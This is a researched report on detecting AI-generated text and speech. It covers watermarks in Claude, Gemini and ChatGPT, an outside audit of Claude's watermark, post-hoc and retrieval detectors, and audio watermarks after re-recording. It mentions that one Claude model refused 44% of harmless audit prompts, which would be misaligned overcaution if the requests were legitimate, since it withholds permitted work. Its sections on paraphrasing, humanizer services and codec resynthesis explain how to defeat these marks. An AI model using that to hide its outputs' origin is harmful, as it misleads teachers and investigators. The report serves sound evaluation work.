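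A detection rate measured in one language is also a poor guide to the rate in others. Xiang Li, the technical report's first author, told China Science Daily that the method should work in any language, but that settings tuned on English cannot be carried over directly to Chinese because the vocabulary and the predictability of the text are too different. OpenAI is introducing textGrain in a market with 24 official languages. The company warns that good results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

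### Between light editing and a complete rewrite

Anthropic gives no detection rates. It expects at least part of the watermark to survive light editing, but expects a rewrite that replaces every word to remove the mark. It adds on its support pages that heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing may make the watermark in Claude's text undetectable.

This is consistent with the research, but most real editing falls between the two extremes. In OpenAI's test, changing every fourth word, which is much less than a complete rewrite, hid most of the watermarks. Claude's scheme is different, but it also computes its random numbers from the preceding words. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many preceding tokens it uses. If the number is four, as in one research copy of SynthID-Text, then by Corradetti's formula 59% of the signal would remain after an editor replaced 10% of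 the tokens, and 24% after an editor replaced 25%.

Anthropic also remarks that after a complete rewrite it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if the question is who chose the words, but a teacher may want to know whether a student worked out an argument, and an investigator whether a model drew up a plan. The argument and the plan can both survive a rewrite that replaces every word.

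### Why tests on open models cannot settle it

Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude, on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. The first answer had a watermark. The second had no watermark but used the same random seed, so any difference from the first came from the watermark. The third had no watermark and used a different seed, which showed how much two ordinary answers differ.

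The researchers decided in advance how large a difference would count. On prose, they could not distinguish the watermark's effect from that of changing the seed. Perplexity fell by 0.3% on both models, and a language model acting as judge preferred the watermarked answer about half the time. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's solutions passed their tests as often with the watermark as without it. Llama's pass rate showed a small but real drop, from 63.8% to 60.7%.

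Detection was weaker, with rates below 60% even on 400-token prose and results barely better than chance on code. Code leaves the model little choice of tokens, and the samples were also short, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens.

Nemecek and colleagues' figures are for unedited text. If an editor replaced a tenth of the tokens and 59% of the signal survived, as in the estimate above, the detection rate at 400 tokens would fall to roughly 20%.

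Results for the same method vary widely with the settings, so the result above is not a reliable estimate for Claude or Gemini. Schäfer and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in nearly all of their 200-token passages, while Nemecek and colleagues detected it in 39% of theirs. Sander and colleagues' copy of textGrain was also easier to detect than OpenAI's own version, even at a stricter false-positive rate. Either the copy applied a stronger watermark or the model that Meta tested wrote less predictable text.

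Nobody outside the companies knows how strongly a deployed watermark influences word choice, how the company calibrated its detector, or how well either works in different languages. A provider may also switch the watermark off wherever the next word is nearly certain. Anthropic says its watermark "isn't applied" in code where a different term would break something. This could mean that the watermark is deliberately switched off there, or just that it has no effect when the model has only one choice.

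Providers could answer most of this with little effort. Nemecek and colleagues ask them to release a detector that reports its score, along with matched outputs with and without the watermark, which providers can produce by changing one configuration flag. Testers need the score to measure the effect of edits. If changing ten words lowers a passage's score from eight standard deviations above chance to five, a yes-or-no detector returns the same result both times, and the tester sees no change until the watermark is almost gone.

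### An audit without the key

Without the key, nobody can check whether a particular paragraph carries Claude's watermark, but an outsider can still look for signs that Claude is using one. Desyatirikov tried this in September and November 2026 (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026).

In SynthID-Text, the preceding words and the key together determine which candidates for the next word get an advantage, so the same preceding words should favour the same candidates each time. The auditor has the model write many short sentences, each containing one of nine controlled sequences followed by a choice of one of four fruits. If the model often picks kiwis after one sequence and rarely after another, and this holds across ten different sentence openings, a watermark is a possible cause.

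None of ten configurations of this test detected a watermark on Claude Fable, although the same test detected SynthID-Text on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text skips a word if the same preceding words have already occurred in the text, and the test had the model copy the controlled sequence from the prompt. If the provider's software counts the prompt as earlier text, the test measures exactly the words that the watermark skips. When Desyatirikov made the small model's watermark work this way, the test could not detect it, though the watermark was still active. It is not known outside Anthropic whether Claude's software does the same.

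In a redesigned test, the model had to compose the sequence itself. On Fable 5.1, the share of answers naming the most popular fruit varied by 57 percentage points between sequences, after an adjustment for the sentence openings. The share varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 points on Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet listed as watermarked.

Desyatirikov had set the rule for declaring a detection in advance. It required a significant effect in Fable and none in Haiku, and the results met both conditions. But it also required Fable's refusals to be spread evenly over the sequences, and they weren't. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the number of refusals per sequence ranged from 78 to 177. If refusals remove some answers more than others, the remaining answers can form a pattern even without a watermark. Further checks suggested that this had not happened, but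 Desyatirikov did not substitute them for the planned rule, so the decision remained inconclusive. The size of the effect couldn't settle the question either, because an open model with no watermark varied by 59 points in the same test.

The November results are more convincing because Anthropic had by then added Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 to its list of watermarked models, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. On the same prompts, the variation in Sonnet 5's answers rose from 12 points to 47, with no refusals, and its pattern across sequences had a correlation of 0.86 with Fable's. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had similar patterns. A natural preference for certain fruits would not appear in an existing model just as its provider says it has added a watermark.

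Only Haiku 4.5 showed no such effect, even after Anthropic listed it as watermarked. Anthropic's warning about changed sampling settings doesn't explain this, since Desyatirikov used the defaults. Sonnet 5's main result also fell short of the planned significance threshold, though Sonnet 5.5's met it. Desyatirikov thinks the most plausible explanation is a watermark with keys shared between models, and has asked Anthropic for access to its detector, which could show whether individual answers carry the mark.

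Even a clear result would not have shown how editing affects a watermark. The test requires thousands of fresh answers to prompts the auditor controls, and it cannot score a paragraph someone has already rewritten.

### The removal tools of August 2026

Thousands of people argued online about Anthropic's announcement. Some objected that the watermark was too easy to remove to be useful, and others that nobody could escape it. The business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions. Within a week, a tool that its makers claimed removed the watermark had more than 10,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked, and they say no one had shown that the removal tools of that period did.

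Good evidence would have been hard to produce because Anthropic's detector was not yet available. To show that a tool removes a watermark, someone has to run a detector on the same texts before and after the tool edits them, using enough texts to estimate a rate. The tools' makers could have tested them on the open-source version of SynthID-Text, but the results might not carry over to Claude.

Some of the excitement may have come from people confusing the watermark with hidden characters. In 2025, people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI called a by-product of training. Software can delete such characters instantly. Claude's watermark has no hidden characters, and people who inspected its text found none. A program that cleans up the formatting but keeps the words therefore leaves the watermark intact. A program that reworded most of the text would probably weaken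 the watermark, but users would have no way to tell whether it had changed enough.

The two complaints about removal don't fit the research on light edits and paraphrase, and both leave out text length and the detector's threshold.

### Processed by Claude, written by someone else

Suppose a Hungarian farmer types a four-page account of a boundary dispute, and a lawyer has Claude translate it into English. Claude generated the English wording, so four pages may well be enough for a detector to find the watermark, even though all the facts and complaints came from the farmer.

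If Claude instead invents the whole account in Hungarian from a one-line request and a human translates it into English, the watermark is lost, because the translator chooses the English words without the key. A detector would then flag the farmer's own testimony and miss the invented one. It would be working correctly both times, since it can only test whether the words on the page follow the key.

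For this reason, Anthropic says only that Claude may have generated or processed a marked text. People also use Claude to summarize and convert documents, and they may cut or combine the results afterwards. The watermark is present in these cases, so detecting it is not a false positive in the usual sense. But people who write in one language and publish in another will produce marked text more often than people who write directly in English, even when all the ideas are their own.

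The strength of the signal doesn't indicate how much a machine contributed either. Li said of textGrain, in the interview with 樊, that the watermark can serve as a lead for checking where a text came from but cannot measure the shares of human and machine writing. The detector adds up evidence over the whole text, so a weak total could come from a report that a model wrote and an editor reworked, or from a person's report with one generated page in the middle.

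Text that passes through two companies' models is even harder to trace. If someone in the EU has ChatGPT translate an essay that Claude wrote, the only remaining watermark will probably be OpenAI's. The companies have no shared detector, so a fact-checker would have to apply to each company separately.

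## Can detectors without a watermark catch rewritten text?

An essay that Claude wrote and ChatGPT then translated has probably lost Claude's watermark, but a language model still chose every word of it. Post-hoc detectors classify a text by its style, so they need no key and depend less on which company's model handled the text last. Some kinds of rewriting barely affect them, while others hide the text's machine origin almost completely.

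### Classifiers and predictability tests

Post-hoc detectors are either classifiers trained on labelled examples or tests of how predictable the text is to a language model. Pangram, a commercial classifier, cuts a long text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a verdict, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). To keep false positives low, its developers look for human texts that it mistakes for AI writing and train it on more of the same kind. RADAR, an open classifier from 2023, was trained in competition with a paraphrasing model so that it would recognize reworded text.

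Predictability tests need no labelled examples. DetectGPT, also from 2023, makes small changes to the text and uses a language model to check whether the original was more probable than the changed versions. Machine text usually was, because a model had picked probable words. Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker version of the same idea.

Predictability alone can mislead when the subject is odd. Even a machine's story about a lighthouse keeper who teaches geometry to crabs will contain improbable words. Binoculars, another test of this type, corrects for this with two related models. It divides how improbable the text is under one model by how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found that human texts typically score around 1.0, and the test flags anything below about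 0.9.

Epoch AI, a research group that tested several detectors in 2026, reports that the commercial detector GPTZero also relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within the text.

### Why a second model can leave the style in place

A watermark depends on one provider's key, but language models in general produce predictable wording. When a second model rewrites the first one's text, it replaces one set of probable words with another, so the result may still look machine-made.

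Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested how well detectors without a watermark catch rewritten text, using 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and four open models. Each model wrote a text on the same topic as the human one and then rewrote its own text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of the first versions and 78% of the rewrites, while Binoculars caught 94% and 83%. Rewriting on this scale would badly damage most of the watermarks tested on open models.

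The models also rewrote the human originals. Fast-DetectGPT caught only 31% of those rewrites, Binoculars 15% and RADAR 12%, although a machine had again produced the final wording. This is probably because a rewrite keeps the facts, order and odd details of its source, including the human author's surprising choices. Perrone and Romano caution that the two kinds of rewrite also differed in how much they changed the text, which accounts for part of the gap.

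*PADBen*, a benchmark by Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), reports a similar result. It starts from 16,233 short human texts and adds machine-written texts, human and machine paraphrases of the human texts, and machine texts that a model rewrote up to three times. Zha and colleagues ran eleven detectors on them. Rewriting made almost no difference when RADAR had to pick the machine text out of a pair, with an AUROC of 0.910 for fresh machine text and 0.909 after three rewrites.

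But RADAR wasn't a usable detector in either case. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 14% of the machine texts in the paired test, both before and after rewriting, and about 6% when it judged texts one at a time. This is probably largely because the texts were very short. Fast-DetectGPT did get worse after rewriting, with its score in the paired test falling from 0.787 to 0.606, so rewriting may remove the stylistic signs that one detector uses but leave those that another uses. Zha and colleagues also tested seven general-purpose language models on the same task, and they did little better than guessing.

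The detectors did worse when both texts in a pair were machine rewrites. When one rewrite came from a human source and the other from a machine source, RADAR's AUROC fell to 0.748 on pairs and 0.633 on single texts, and nearly all the other detectors were close to chance. The hardest task was to distinguish a machine text rewritten once by a model from the same text rewritten three times. Every detector failed at it, and RADAR's AUROC on pairs was 0.526. A detector may therefore show that a model reworded a text but give little indication of whether a human or a machine wrote the original, or how many times a model reworded it.

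### From the 2023 experiment to current models

The best-known evidence that paraphrase defeats post-hoc detectors comes from *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-2 XL continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, then reworded the results with a model they had trained to paraphrase whole paragraphs. They ran the same detectors on both versions, with each threshold set to allow 1% false positives. The heaviest rewording cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, and the green-list watermark's from 100% to 57.2%. By an automatic measure, 94% of the rewordings stayed at least as close to the original meaning as a typical human paraphrase.

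Most of the detectors performed poorly even before the text was paraphrased. GPTZero, then a few months old, caught 13.9% of the unedited text, and OpenAI's classifier caught 21.6%. DetectGPT caught 70.3%, but only 14.3% when the unedited text came from a larger model. The experiment shows how fragile detectors were in early 2023, and its figures don't apply to products that their makers have retrained many times since.

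Predictability tests still seem to be the more fragile kind of detector. Shportko and Verbitsky compared Binoculars with a trained classifier and a set of five simple measures, such as average word length and how much sentence length varies. They tested each alone and in combination, then repeated the test with 201 paraphrased machine texts and 201 human ones. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-made with the share of machine texts that the detector flags.

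| Method | F1 before | F1 after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| Trained classifier | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Five simple measures | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| All three combined | 0.806 | 0.672 |

Combining the methods gave a clear advantage on the original texts and almost none on the paraphrased ones. The sample is small, and F1 doesn't hold the false-positive rate fixed, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform at a 1% false-positive rate.

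Paraphrasing machine text does not always make it harder to detect. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, found that two detectors caught more machine text after plain paraphrase, but several kinds of detector became much less effective when the rewriting was guided by a detector. A convincing test of a detector's robustness therefore has to include text altered specifically to avoid detection, not just ordinary paraphrase.

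With current models, a predictability test can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, compared 92 passages of prose from US federal agencies with versions that AI models had rewritten in a stereotypically machine-like style. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.54 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.57. On the 38 passages rewritten by models from 2026, the figures were 0.37 and 0.39. Values below 0.5 mean that the tests usually rated the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite.

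Wang and colleagues don't know the cause, though they ruled out differences in line breaks. The content originally came from humans, and Perrone and Romano also saw these tests fail on such content. Another model, built to make machine text look human, then rewrote the passages again, which raised the AUROC of the two tests to 0.65 and 0.69.

### Retrieval: searching the provider's own records

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval detection as a remedy. It ignores style and works in four steps:

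1. When the model produces a text, the provider saves it with a numerical summary of its content.
2. When someone submits a suspect text, the software computes the same kind of summary for it.
3. It finds the stored text that is most similar.
4. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software reports that the model generated the text.

An exact copy of an archived text always matches. To catch paraphrases, the provider has to lower the match threshold, which also flags more human texts that resemble something in the archive. Because the method checks a text against the archive instead of judging its style, it would still work if machine prose became indistinguishable from human prose. The theoretical limit on style detectors therefore doesn't apply to it.

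Krishna and colleagues built two archives, each with 15 million texts generated by a language model. One held text in the style of books and the other text in the style of Wikipedia articles. They then paraphrased 2,000 of the texts and searched the archives for matches. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the search caught 97.3% of the book paraphrases and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones.

The better of the two search methods was an old one that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. In an archive of 9,000 answers, it found 95.2% of the heaviest paraphrases, while the other method, which compares embeddings, found 75.4%. Names, technical terms and other rare words often survive a paraphrase, which probably explains the difference. Word matching would probably do badly after translation, which leaves few shared words.

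An archive's main limit is that it covers only one provider's output, and nobody keeps central records of what people generate with open models on their own computers. The search also struggled with short texts. It found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases with 20-word queries, and worked well only with queries of about 50 words or more.

Storage is a smaller obstacle than privacy. Krishna and colleagues estimated that one month of ChatGPT's output in 2023, about a trillion tokens, would fit on a 5-terabyte portable hard disk. But anyone who can query the archive can submit a guess at what someone else's private text contained and learn whether the model produced something similar. Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting access to trusted users, such as college teachers, limiting the number of queries and returning only a yes or no. These measures reduce the risk, but the archive still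 holds everyone's outputs.

Independently written text can also match something in the archive. A model that has answered thousands of questions about the causes of the First World War has probably produced something close to any competent student's essay on them. Larger archives produce more such matches. When the Wikipedia archive grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, detection fell from 90.0% to 80.4%, because keeping false positives at 1% required a stricter threshold. With the book archive, detection fell by only one percentage point.

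False positives could rise as the archive of stored texts grows. For a rough estimate, suppose each stored text has the same small, independent chance of matching a given human essay, and that 1% of human essays are wrongly flagged when the archive holds 15 million texts. At the same threshold, an archive of 150 million would wrongly flag about 10%, and one of 1.5 billion about 63%. Krishna and colleagues expected a popular service to store almost 2 billion outputs a year. Real matches aren't independent, and better search methods would help, but only a provider has an archive large enough to test this.

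If a model recites a famous human text, such as the Gettysburg Address, the archive would list it as machine output. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to recognize text that the model has only repeated.

Retrieval also becomes less accurate when someone paraphrases a text repeatedly. A 2023 survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, mentions a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut retrieval accuracy by 75%. According to the survey, it is unclear whether the search missed texts with the same meaning or whether the meaning had changed. If it had, finding no match was arguably correct.

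### Commercial detectors on untouched text

The best commercial AI detectors are now useful for checking text that comes straight from a model, although early failures gave detectors a reputation for being useless.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. On 297 passages that current models had written from a simple request, Pangram missed none, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test, in which Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts and caught all the unaltered text from recent models.

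Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 wrong flags in 10,000 human essays, if the passages were independent. But Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. The result is still much better than anyone could have reported in 2023.

Results depend heavily on the choice of detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the same three products and an open classifier trained on GPT-2's output, using 1,992 human passages and matching texts from four newer models. With the threshold at the midpoint of each detector's scale, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the open classifier 95%. Poor results from a free detector of that generation are therefore not evidence that current commercial ones perform badly.

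### Text altered to look human

The best detectors are now reliable, but only on text that nobody has altered to fool them. Companies sell services, often called humanizers, that rewrite machine text to make it look human. Three studies with no authors from detector vendors ran Pangram and GPTZero on text before and after it was altered to look human. Jabarian and Imas altered all of their machine passages. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, used magazine and news articles generated by OpenAI's o1-pro model, 30 unaltered and 30 altered. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a Gemini model rewrite the abstracts of academic papers and then altered the rewrites.

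| Test | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Machine text caught before alteration | Caught after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Pangram | 2% | 100% | 90% |
| Russell and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.7% | 77% | 47% |
| Jabarian and Imas, range over genres | Pangram | 0–0.8% | 98–100% | nearly all |
| Jabarian and Imas, range over genres | GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 93–100% | about half or less in most genres |
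| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram | 0% | 81% | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | GPTZero | 0% | 56% | 4% |

Pangram's detection rate on altered text ranges from nearly 100% to 1.5% across these studies, which used different rewriting services and different versions of the detector. A classifier can recognize a service's output if its training data included similar text, and it may need retraining when the service changes its method. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), written by Pangram employees, showed that training on altered text restores detection, including for services outside the training data. The later result from Karr and colleagues suggests that this doesn't hold for all such services.

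Catching more altered text also tends to produce more false positives. Pangram says that some of its internal models detect altered text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing. Russell and colleagues tested a Pangram version tuned for altered text alongside the standard one. The tuned version caught 29 of 30 altered articles, compared with 27 for the standard version, and wrongly flagged three of 30 human articles, compared with two. These numbers are very small, but the differences are consistent with Pangram's explanation.

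Altering a text to evade a detector can introduce errors that a careful reader would notice. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the alterations kept the scientific meaning, but Wang and colleagues checked whether 11 commercial services preserved specific details. Each service changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but ten of the services still altered numbers or names in at least a fifth of the documents.

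Detectors can also miss machine text that hasn't been rewritten. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more. Short passages can be harder to catch too. Jabarian and Imas found that on passages under 50 words, Pangram mostly stayed accurate, while GPTZero missed 5% to 14% of blog posts from three of the four models.

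### Writing that is partly human

Tests with purely human and purely machine text also leave out the kind of text on which detectors disagree most. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 published articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. Nobody knows how those articles were written, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

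Both products can return a "mixed" verdict, and the error rate depends on how an institution treats it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT existed. False positives were very rare when only the "AI" label counted. For GPTZero, they were about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

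Karr and colleagues tested lighter AI help, in which a model polished a human-written abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. In this test, an author who had AI polish their own abstract was far more likely to be flagged than someone who had AI write one and then paid to have it altered. The flags are correct as evidence that a model changed the wording, but a university would be wrong to treat them as evidence that a machine did the thinking.

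The results for untouched abstracts from 2023–25 are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 15% of them and GPTZero 9%, while neither flagged any from ten years earlier. Researchers may have used AI to write them, or academic style may have changed. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones. Scores rose with the share of long and academic words, which may be more common in theology.

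### Experienced human readers

People who know what machine prose looks like can detect it better than most software. Russell and colleagues paid readers to judge 300 English articles, half written by humans and half by machines. Readers who rarely used language models, or didn't use them for writing, caught 57% of the machine articles in the first round and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They were close to guessing, but they were confident in their answers.

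Five readers who often used AI for writing did far better, without training. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300 and never labelled a human-written article as AI. It also caught all 30 altered o1-pro articles, while GPTZero caught fewer than half. The readers noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, and alteration rarely removed all of these.

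A single expert is much less dependable than five. One reader caught none of the altered articles because he or she took an informal tone as a sign of a human author, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in that round. The choice of experts also favoured good results, because the researchers recruited four of them for having backgrounds similar to that of a reader who had done almost perfectly. All the articles were non-fiction of under 1,000 words, and the models date from 2024. At $2 per article for each reader, a panel of five would cost $100,000 to check 10,000 essays, so this method suits a few disputed cases better than routine checks.

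Russell and colleagues turned the readers' clues into a written guide for two OpenAI models, but the models caught at most one of the 30 altered articles. By late 2026, Wang and colleagues had much more success with Jev, a general model for choosing between options. They simply asked it who had produced each of their federal passages, and it separated human originals from altered text with an AUROC of 0.86. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 57% of the altered passages. At its natural threshold of 50%, it caught 80% but also attributed 24% of the human originals to AI.

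## What survives when audio is re-recorded or re-encoded?

A text loses its watermark when someone replaces the words. A speech recording can lose the evidence of its machine origin even if the words and the voice stay the same, because that evidence consists of tiny details in the sound. Playing the recording through a loudspeaker and re-recording it with a microphone alters those details, and so does software that compresses speech and generates it again.

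### How an audio watermark works

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave. Speech recordings often have 16,000 samples per second. An audio watermark changes the samples slightly.

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents AudioSeal, a watermark from Meta that uses two neural networks. The generator takes a clip and produces a faint sound of the same length, which the software adds to the clip. The detector estimates the probability that the watermark is present in each sample. If the average over the clip passes a threshold, the clip counts as watermarked. The individual probabilities also show which part of a longer recording came from the machine.

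The researchers trained the two networks together. Training penalized audible differences and pushed the watermark towards moments and frequencies where the speech is loud, because people don't notice a faint extra sound there. It also rewarded correct detection after the software filtered the clip, added noise or an echo, or changed its speed. The software applied distortions more often if they caused more errors. The trained detector takes the place of a key.

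WavMark, a watermark developed at Microsoft (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), hides 32 bits in every second of audio. It alters the spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. Some of the bits form a fixed pattern that marks where a segment begins. The decoder tries about 20 starting points per second of audio until it finds the pattern, and it still works if the starting point is off by up to a tenth of a second.

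A speech-deepfake detector is a post-hoc detector, trained on genuine and synthetic recordings to recognize traces that speech generators leave. San Roman and colleagues expect such detectors to fail more often as synthetic speech becomes more realistic.

### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

When someone plays a cloned voice on a laptop and records it with a phone, the laptop's loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) played the same sentence through two loudspeakers and found that each weakened the frequencies above 4 kHz differently. The sound reaches the phone directly and then again, slightly later, after bouncing off the walls. The phone's microphone filters the sound further and picks up background noise.

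If x is the original sound and y the recording, then approximately

y(t) = Σₖ h(k) x(t − k) + n(t)

where n is the noise and h is the impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Every sample in the recording is therefore a mixture of many earlier samples from the original, which smears any fine detail that a detector relies on. Timing changes as well. The recording starts at an arbitrary moment, and the clocks in the two devices may run at slightly different speeds.

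### Deepfake detectors after re-recording

Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured the effect of re-recording with real equipment. They played 240 genuine and 240 synthetic clips in six languages through each of 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, which gave 132.5 hours of recordings.

The study reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. All six openly available detectors did worse on the re-recorded clips. The researchers then retrained the best one on five datasets. The most successful version had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recorded clips.

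The next table shows how often this version classified each kind of speech correctly at a fixed threshold. The first four rows are speech generators. The last column shows results after Müller and colleagues retrained the detector on speech with simulated room and equipment effects.

| Speech | Original file | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
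| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Before retraining, the detector missed about 45% of the re-recorded fakes on average but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the genuine recordings. A flag on a re-recorded clip is therefore still good evidence of synthesis, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the clip is genuine. The equal error rate of 18.2% makes the detector look better than it was, because it is calculated with the threshold reset to suit re-recorded audio.

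Adding noise to the original files changed the share of fakes detected by at most 3.1 percentage points for any generator, so noise was not the main cause. That left filtering and echoes, so the researchers retrained the detector with impulse responses, which lowered the equal error rate on the recordings to 11.0%. The impulse responses came from the same rooms and devices as the test recordings, so the improvement would probably be smaller in a room not used in training.

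Two later datasets support that suspicion. Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) found in *EchoFake* that detectors trained on existing datasets averaged 59.6% accuracy on replayed audio. The researchers also trained new detectors on recordings from 16 combinations of devices, rooms and distances. The best of these had an equal error rate of 0.27% under familiar conditions and 11.86% with new speakers, generators and equipment.

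He and colleagues tested how new equipment and new generators each affect detection. They re-recorded about 185,000 synthetic Chinese utterances with 90 pairs of devices. Their detector correctly classified 97.0% of replayed fakes from unfamiliar generators, 83.0% of those from unfamiliar devices, and 73.8% when both were unfamiliar. All the test clips were fakes, so these results don't show how often the detector mislabels real speech.

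He and colleagues reduced the equal error rate on Zhang and colleagues' test with new equipment from 11.86% to 3.05%. That figure isn't comparable with Müller's 11.0%, because both EchoFake and ReplayFactor count a replayed recording of a real person as an attack. This makes sense for a bank that identifies customers by voice, since customers should be speaking live. But a journalist with a phone recording of a television broadcast needs to know whether the original voice was real. The detector was much worse at determining this, with F1 scores on Müller's recordings of only 38% for replayed genuine speech and 40% for replayed fakes.

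### Watermarks after re-recording

Most of the evidence on whether watermarks survive re-recording comes from simulation. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) applied impulse responses from real rooms to 1,000 watermarked clips. At a false-positive rate of 1%, AudioSeal's detection rate fell from 100% to 81.7%, while WavMark's stayed at 100%. Both rates stayed above 98% when noise was added or when high frequencies were removed.

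These results suggest that a watermark built to survive distortion may survive re-recording in a room better than the accidental traces of synthesis do. But the WavMark test used no loudspeaker or microphone, and it assumed that the decoder already knew where each one-second segment began, which removes one of the difficulties of a real recording. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also simulated recording and transmission conditions, for ten watermarking methods, and found that both the method and a change of conditions affected how stable detection was.

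Speed changes are a more obvious weakness. In *NeuMark*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) varied the speed of watermarked speech by up to 20%, and detection of both AudioSeal and WavMark fell almost to chance. San Roman and colleagues had trained AudioSeal on speed changes, so training on a distortion doesn't guarantee that a watermark survives it. The clocks of two ordinary devices differ by far less than 20%, so this result applies more to deliberately sped-up clips than to re-recording.

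A search of the 2026 literature found no published test that clearly played watermarked AI speech through a loudspeaker, re-recorded it and measured how often the watermark survived. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) reports detection accuracies of 95% to 100% in a home, an office, a laboratory and outdoors. But its watermark is meant for live phone calls, so these figures don't measure how often a watermark survives when someone plays and re-records a finished file.

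### Why neural codecs remove watermarks

A codec, such as MP3, is software that compresses sound and restores it. In Juvela's test, both AudioSeal and WavMark survived even heavy MP3 compression. A neural codec uses two neural networks. The first, the encoder, turns the sound into a series of vectors, called its latent representation. The codec replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook, and often encodes the remaining error with further codebooks. It stores only the entry numbers, and the second network, the decoder, generates new sound from them. Running audio through this whole process is called neural codec resynthesis.

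Uncompressed speech at 24,000 16-bit samples a second takes 384,000 bits per second. The lowest-bitrate codecs in Juvela's test use about 1,000. For speech to sound right at that rate, a codec has to keep what a listener would notice, such as the words and the speaker's voice, and drop nearly everything else. A watermark is meant to go unnoticed. If it moves a vector too little to change which codebook entry is closest, the codec stores the same numbers as it would without the watermark, so none of the watermark reaches the decoder.

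At a 1% false-positive rate, Juvela detected the AudioSeal watermark in 0.9% to 2.2% of clips after resynthesis by each of four newer codecs, and WavMark in 0.2% to 2.2%. Audio with no watermark would be flagged at about the same rate. AudioSeal was detected much more often after resynthesis by two older codecs, EnCodec and DAC. Its networks are based on EnCodec, and Juvela notes that its training included EnCodec resynthesis.

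Neural codecs are useful for sending speech over slow connections, and many speech generators are built around them, so a watermarked clip may pass through one in an ordinary editing or voice-conversion program.

### Placing the watermark inside the codec

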